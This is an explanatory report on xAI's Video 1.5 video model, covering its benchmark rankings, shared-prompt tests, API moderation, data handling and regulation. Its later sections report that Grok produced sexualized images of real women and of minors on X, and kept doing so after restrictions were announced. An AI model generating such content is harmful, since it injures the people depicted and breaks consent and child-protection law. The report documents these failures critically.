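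In the October ranking, the top seven models score between 1,121 and 1,140, close enough that their order is uncertain. FLUX 3 follows 35 points lower, at 1,086, and Video 1.5 comes next, probably in ninth or tenth place. Artificial Analysis has since described v2.1 of the test, which has new prompts, so these places may already have changed.

Developers' spending doesn't closely follow the rankings. OpenRouter's *Video Model Rankings* (2026), from late November, places Video 1.5 Lite fourth by weekly requests, with 43,000, and the earlier model ninth, with 15,000. Video 1.5 isn't in the top ten, so it received no more than about 13,000 requests that week. Many developers seem willing to accept lower quality for a lower price.

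### With sound and without

Artificial Analysis runs separate votes for silent clips and clips with sound. The August results show a difference that a single score would hide.

| August 2026 | Video 1.5 | Earlier model | Gap | Votes Video 1.5 would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sound | 1,111 | 1,076 | 35 | 55% |
| Silent | 1,328 | 1,325 | 3 | 50% |

When voters couldn't hear the clips, they had almost no preference between xAI's two models. With sound, they preferred the newer one by a margin larger than the uncertainty in the two scores.

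This fits xAI's claim that speech in Video 1.5 is clearer and better synchronized. It is weaker support for the claim of better motion and physics, which voters should also have noticed in silent clips. However, the two results come from separate sets of votes, and the prompts in the silent vote may not have brought out the improvement. Voters also judge each clip as a whole, so they may have preferred the newer model for its background music rather than its speech.

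Rankings of silent clips and clips with sound can differ for several reasons. Only viewers who hear a clip will notice that a speaker's lips close half a second before her words end. The competitors also differ, because a model that can't produce sound appears only on the silent ranking. And each ranking has its own scale, so Video 1.5's score being 217 points higher without sound doesn't show how good its audio is.

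Arena ranks video models with and without audio on the same leaderboard, and Google's Veo 3, for example, has an entry for each version. Readers therefore can't tell from Video 1.5's score how much of the model's appeal comes from the soundtrack.

### Twelve shared prompts

OpenRouter gives the same 12 prompts to every video model it tests and publishes the full prompts with the results. Most of the prompts have a clear right answer, so they are a useful check on xAI's claims about motion and physics. Most of the comparisons included 28 models.

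| Prompt | What the clip has to show | Video 1.5's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Red, then green, then amber | Tied 1st of 28 |
| Wrong-way escalator | A ball bouncing down an escalator that moves up | Tied 1st of 28 |
| Sign stays readable | A shop sign that keeps its spelling as the camera approaches | Tied 1st of 28 |
| Walk out | A person leaving the frame with the same face and clothes | Tied 1st of 26 |
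| Continuous shot | One full circle around a statue of a horse | Tied 2nd of 28 |
| Mirror walk | A man whose reflection matches his steps | Tied 4th of 28 |
| Domino run | Eight dominoes falling in one chain | Tied 7th of 28 |
| Glass of water | An orange knocking over a glass, and the water spreading | Tied 15th of 28 |
| Five candles | Candles going out in order, from left to right | Tied 17th of 28 |
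| Frozen crowd | Motionless people below moving flags | Tied 22nd of 28 |
| Behind the pillar | A woman who looks the same after passing behind a pillar | Tied 22nd of 28 |
| Steaming mug | Steam drifting while everything else stays still | Tied 25th of 27 |

Two of the three worst results are for scenes in which nearly everything should stay still. The model may tend to add movement where the prompt forbids it, although a rank doesn't show what went wrong. Such a tendency would matter more in a quiet shot of a steaming cup than in an action trailer.

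The two prompts closest to xAI's promise of "more believable weight and momentum" are the dominoes and the glass of water. The model placed seventh and 15th on them, which are respectable results. It also kept a person's appearance unchanged in one test but ranked low in a similar test with a pillar in the way.

OpenRouter doesn't explain on its page who judged the clips or how. Ties make some ranks look more precise than they are. If seven models failed the frozen-crowd test equally, all seven would be "tied 22nd of 28", which means tied for last. An easy prompt could have a dozen models tied for first.

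Ten of the 12 prompts use text alone, so part of the result depends on the image generator that makes the hidden first still. When a shop sign is spelled correctly, for example, the lettering is already in the still and the video model only has to preserve it. The other two prompts, the steaming mug and the person walking out, start from a supplied reference image. Video 1.5 came close to last on one and tied for first on the other.

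### Physics benchmarks

Two academic benchmarks from 2026 test a Grok video model on physics, but neither provides clear results for Video 1.5.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (June 2026) tested the earlier model, which it calls "Grok Imagine Video". The price it gives, $0.352 per clip, is exactly the earlier model's price of $0.35 for five seconds at 720p plus the $0.002 fee for an input image. The same clip on Video 1.5 would have cost $0.71.

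The benchmark's settings also show why a single test clip is weak evidence. Some video models let the user set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation, so that a researcher can repeat a test and get the same clip. The earlier Grok model didn't offer one, so a second attempt at the same prompt could turn out better or worse by chance.

*RigidBench* (August 2026) compares eight image-to-video models on the motion of solid objects, using 100 examples and several measures. It lists xAI's model as "Grok Imagine", which could mean either the earlier model or Video 1.5, so the scores can't be used as evidence about Video 1.5.

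The study is still useful for judging any claim of "better physics", because the best model depends on the measure. ATE-3D measures the error in an object's path through space, while SSIM measures how closely the structure of each frame matches the real footage. A model can do well on SSIM even when the ball in its video follows the wrong path. Seedance 2.0 Fast had a smaller path error than Grok Imagine on at least 65 of the 100 examples, but Grok Imagine had the better SSIM on at least 91.

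xAI's announcement doesn't say which of these qualities improved, or by how much. Artificial Analysis may eventually provide a better test, since its newer method includes separate rankings for physics, audio synchronization and lip-synced dialogue once each category has enough votes.

### What votes on short clips leave out

Voters judge clips that are shorter than the model's maximum. Artificial Analysis uses ten-second clips. Arena's median cost of $1.12 per video for Video 1.5 matches the price of eight seconds at 720p. xAI promises that movement "holds together over the length of a clip", but these voters would not see a fault that appears in the 13th second of a 15-second clip.

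The votes are also of little use for judging longer projects, because each one covers a single clip made from a single starting image. They can't show whether an actor keeps the same face and voice across six separate shots. The image-to-video tests also don't cover reference images, preset voices or keyframes. Arena added an entry called grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent in September, but to its text-to-video ranking, and its score shouldn't be read as a result for the ordinary model.

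A vote records which of two clips is better, even if both are unusable because, for example, the hands have too many fingers. So Elo scores don't measure how many attempts it takes to get a usable clip.

The Arena and Artificial Analysis scores may also be a poor guide for users of the Grok apps. The entries are for Video 1.5, and Artificial Analysis' rankings with sound have no separate entry for Fast. If xAI gave up some quality to reach 25 seconds, these scores wouldn't show it.

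A business with one particular job for the model will probably learn more from a small trial than from any of the rankings. A furniture shop could animate the same photograph of an armchair ten times and count the clips in which the stitching, legs and color still match the photograph. Ten clips of ten seconds each at 720p would cost $14.10.

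## Usage rules and reports of misuse: what may be generated and what happens to the data

xAI bans its customers from undressing real people, putting them in sexual scenes or deceptively impersonating them, and it reviews generated media against its content policy. Its safeguards failed badly in early January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of women and children on X, xAI's social network. At least two official inquiries into that episode are still open. The published findings concern still images made with Grok on X or with Grok Imagine, and none of them identifies Video 1.5 or the Imagine API as the source.

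### Why animating a photograph raises questions of consent

A user can give Video 1.5 a photograph of someone without that person's knowledge. The clip opens on that photograph, so the person's face, clothes and surroundings are right from the first frame, and a viewer who recognizes them has some reason to believe the rest of the clip.

Speech makes this more serious because someone could use an employee's staff portrait and a written prompt to generate a video of her announcing her resignation, with her lips matching the words. The voice probably wouldn't be hers, since xAI lets only trusted partners supply their own recordings. A colleague might notice the difference, but a customer who had never heard her speak couldn't make that comparison.

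### What xAI's rules forbid

The current acceptable use policy, which xAI publishes under its newer name, SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on 14 August. It applies to consumers, developers and businesses, so the same rules cover the Grok apps and the Imagine API.

The policy bans "undressing or nudifying" real people or otherwise altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. It also bans pornographic likenesses of real people, defamatory depictions of them and deceptive impersonation. The fake resignation would probably break the impersonation rule. Users may not sexualize or exploit children in any way, and xAI reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the US. xAI can suspend or close the accounts of people who break the rules.

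xAI has no general ban on sexual content involving invented adults, and it does not tell users to get a person's permission before making a harmless clip of them. Someone who animates a neighbor's photograph so that she waves at the camera still has to respect her privacy and her right to control commercial use of her likeness, but what that requires depends on local law.

The August policy came two months after general availability, so it doesn't show exactly what customers had agreed to in June. xAI's January 2025 version already banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualization of children, so the pictures of children that Grok made in January 2026 broke a rule xAI had published a year earlier. The privacy rule in the 2025 version was a single line, while the current one names undressing and impersonation.

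### What a developer sees when xAI blocks a clip

The `respect_moderation` field shows whether a finished clip passed moderation, and it is "true" in xAI's sample response. xAI gives no example of a clip that failed, so it is unclear whether the developer would still receive a working link to it. An app that shows clips to the public should check the field first.

If moderation blocks a request, the job fails with the error code `invalid_argument`. The same code covers an unsupported length, an unusable image and a prompt that is too long, so a program can't determine from the code alone whether shortening the prompt would help. The accompanying error message may be more specific, but xAI's only sample is for an empty prompt.

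Checking the uploaded picture isn't enough for a tool like this, because the model adds movement and speech that weren't in the photograph.

### Training and data retention

xAI's *Image & Video Overview* states in its compliance section that generated media is reviewed against the company's content policy and "is not used for training". The statement doesn't mention the photographs and prompts that customers send, and it is addressed to API customers, so it isn't a promise to users of the Grok apps. xAI doesn't specify whether software or staff carry out the review. A company that wants to animate pictures of an unreleased product should check whether its contract answers these questions.

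In the same section, xAI advertises "EU data residency options", which would let customers keep their data in Europe, but it currently lists only US server regions for Video 1.5. The European option may cover other models, or xAI may arrange it separately for large customers.

Cloudflare's page for the earlier video model lists "Zero data retention" as "Yes". A July copy of its page for the Video 1.5 preview has no such label. Cloudflare may have left it out by accident, but its promise about the earlier model doesn't necessarily cover the preview.

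The earlier model's page carries the label "Zero data retention" but doesn't explain what it covers. For models on its own machines, Cloudflare says that it doesn't normally keep a customer's inputs or outputs after delivering the response, and that it doesn't train AI models on them. It warns that when a customer uses its gateway to reach another company's model, that company may process and keep the content under its own terms. xAI's video models seem to be in this second group. The label may reflect a special arrangement with xAI, but it can hardly mean that xAI stores nothing, since xAI has to hold a finished clip at least until someone downloads it.

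### Watermarks and safety tests

A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in the picture or sound. Provenance metadata is a record stored in the file that can show an AI model made the video. Either could help a newspaper check a suspicious clip, though metadata is easily lost when someone copies or re-encodes the video.

xAI's video guide mentions neither. The company's usage policy does prohibit removing "embedded provenance metadata or watermarks", which implies that at least some Grok output contains them. That is too little to establish that Video 1.5 clips do. Developers can inspect a downloaded file for metadata, but a hidden watermark usually takes the maker's own software to detect.

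European law may now require xAI to put a machine-readable mark on the videos its model generates. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies that put generative AI systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output this way. Video 1.5 came out in June, so that deadline would apply to it if xAI offers it in the EU. xAI last updated its video guide on 13 November and may have added a mark since.

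xAI doesn't appear to have published a model card for Video 1.5, or any other safety evaluation of it. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, the tests it has passed or failed and its known risks. Without one, outsiders don't know how often xAI's filters miss a forbidden request or block a harmless one. A company that wants to let its own customers upload photographs has to test this itself.

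### The image scandal of early 2026

The first reports of misuse came at the start of January, five months before the Video 1.5 preview. Grok had created and posted images of minors in minimal clothing when users on X prompted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The images were later taken down. Users were also asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* describes results showing women in transparent bikinis.

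Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, not from a court or regulator.

xAI announced restrictions in mid-January. It had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and the change applied to paying subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) described a narrower promise, under which Grok would stop generating images of undressed real people where such images are illegal. The two reports may describe separate parts of the same announcement.

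Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people after the restrictions, even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article is from October but gives no date for the test, so it isn't evidence of how Grok behaved that month.

In June, WIRED reported finding explicit depictions of famous women among the public creations on Grok Imagine. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

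#### What the findings mean for Video 1.5

The January reports are about still images, and mostly about a feature that let people on X ask Grok to alter a photograph. They show that xAI had released a tool for altering photographs of real people without adequate safeguards. Video 1.5 also works from photographs, but the reports predate it, so they can't show how well its filters work.

WIRED's findings are more relevant because they concern Grok Imagine. But IBTimes UK calls the tool an image generator and doesn't name a model. Some of the material could also have been months old when WIRED found it.

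There is even less evidence about the API. Journalists can search public posts on X, but a clip made through the API may appear in another company's app with no sign that xAI's model produced it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that the API is safer. Some companies that build on the API probably add their own checks, while others may rely entirely on xAI's.

Understaffing may have contributed to the failures. Vergnolle, citing internal documents reported by the Washington Post, writes that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. That was before Video 1.5 and the November 2026 layoffs, so the figure doesn't show how many people work on safeguards now.

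### The official inquiries

The main inquiries concern X's role as a social network or its handling of personal data. The table gives the latest status of each inquiry, as far as public sources make it clear.

| Authority | What it is examining | Opened, 2026 | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | X's duties under the Online Safety Act | 12 January | Open, narrowed on 14 October |
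| European Commission | X's duties under the Digital Services Act | January | Open on 3 December |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's use of personal data to make the images | February | Unclear |
| California's attorney general | Possible violations of state law | By 15 January | Unclear |

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also opened an investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an article by the law firm CMS.

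Ofcom has publicly gone further than other regulators, but it hasn't decided whether X broke the law. In October it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornographic posts, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom notes that the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix isn't evidence about Grok's filters. The rest of the case concerns illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. If Ofcom rules against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It plans another update before the end of the year.

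A ruling against X might not affect the API directly. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The case is about what people can share and see on X, and developers who make clips through the API may never post them there.

The Irish inquiry could have more influence on how companies build such tools. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data, built in data protection from the start, and assessed the risks beforehand. Any company that lets Europeans upload photographs of other people for Video 1.5 to animate may face the same questions.

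One issue in the European Commission's case is whether X should have treated Grok as a risk. Large platforms have to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate content of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers video and audio as well as images, Faisal reports, and the fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

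The EU ban on AI nudification apps could also cover a general tool such as Video 1.5, not just apps built for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such content, such as abuse detection and safe prompt design. xAI would therefore need more than a ban in its usage policy, and the main question would be whether its checks on requests and finished clips are adequate.

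The law makes an exception only for explicit, informed and specific consent, and an uploaded photograph contains no evidence of that. The simplest way for xAI to comply is to block all sexual content showing real people, which its usage policy already forbids whether or not they consent. To enforce that, its system has to distinguish real people from invented ones, which is difficult from a realistic picture alone.

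The ban covers using such a system as well as selling one. A European company that builds a photo animation app on the Imagine API may therefore have its own duties, and would be unwise to rely on xAI's moderation without testing it.
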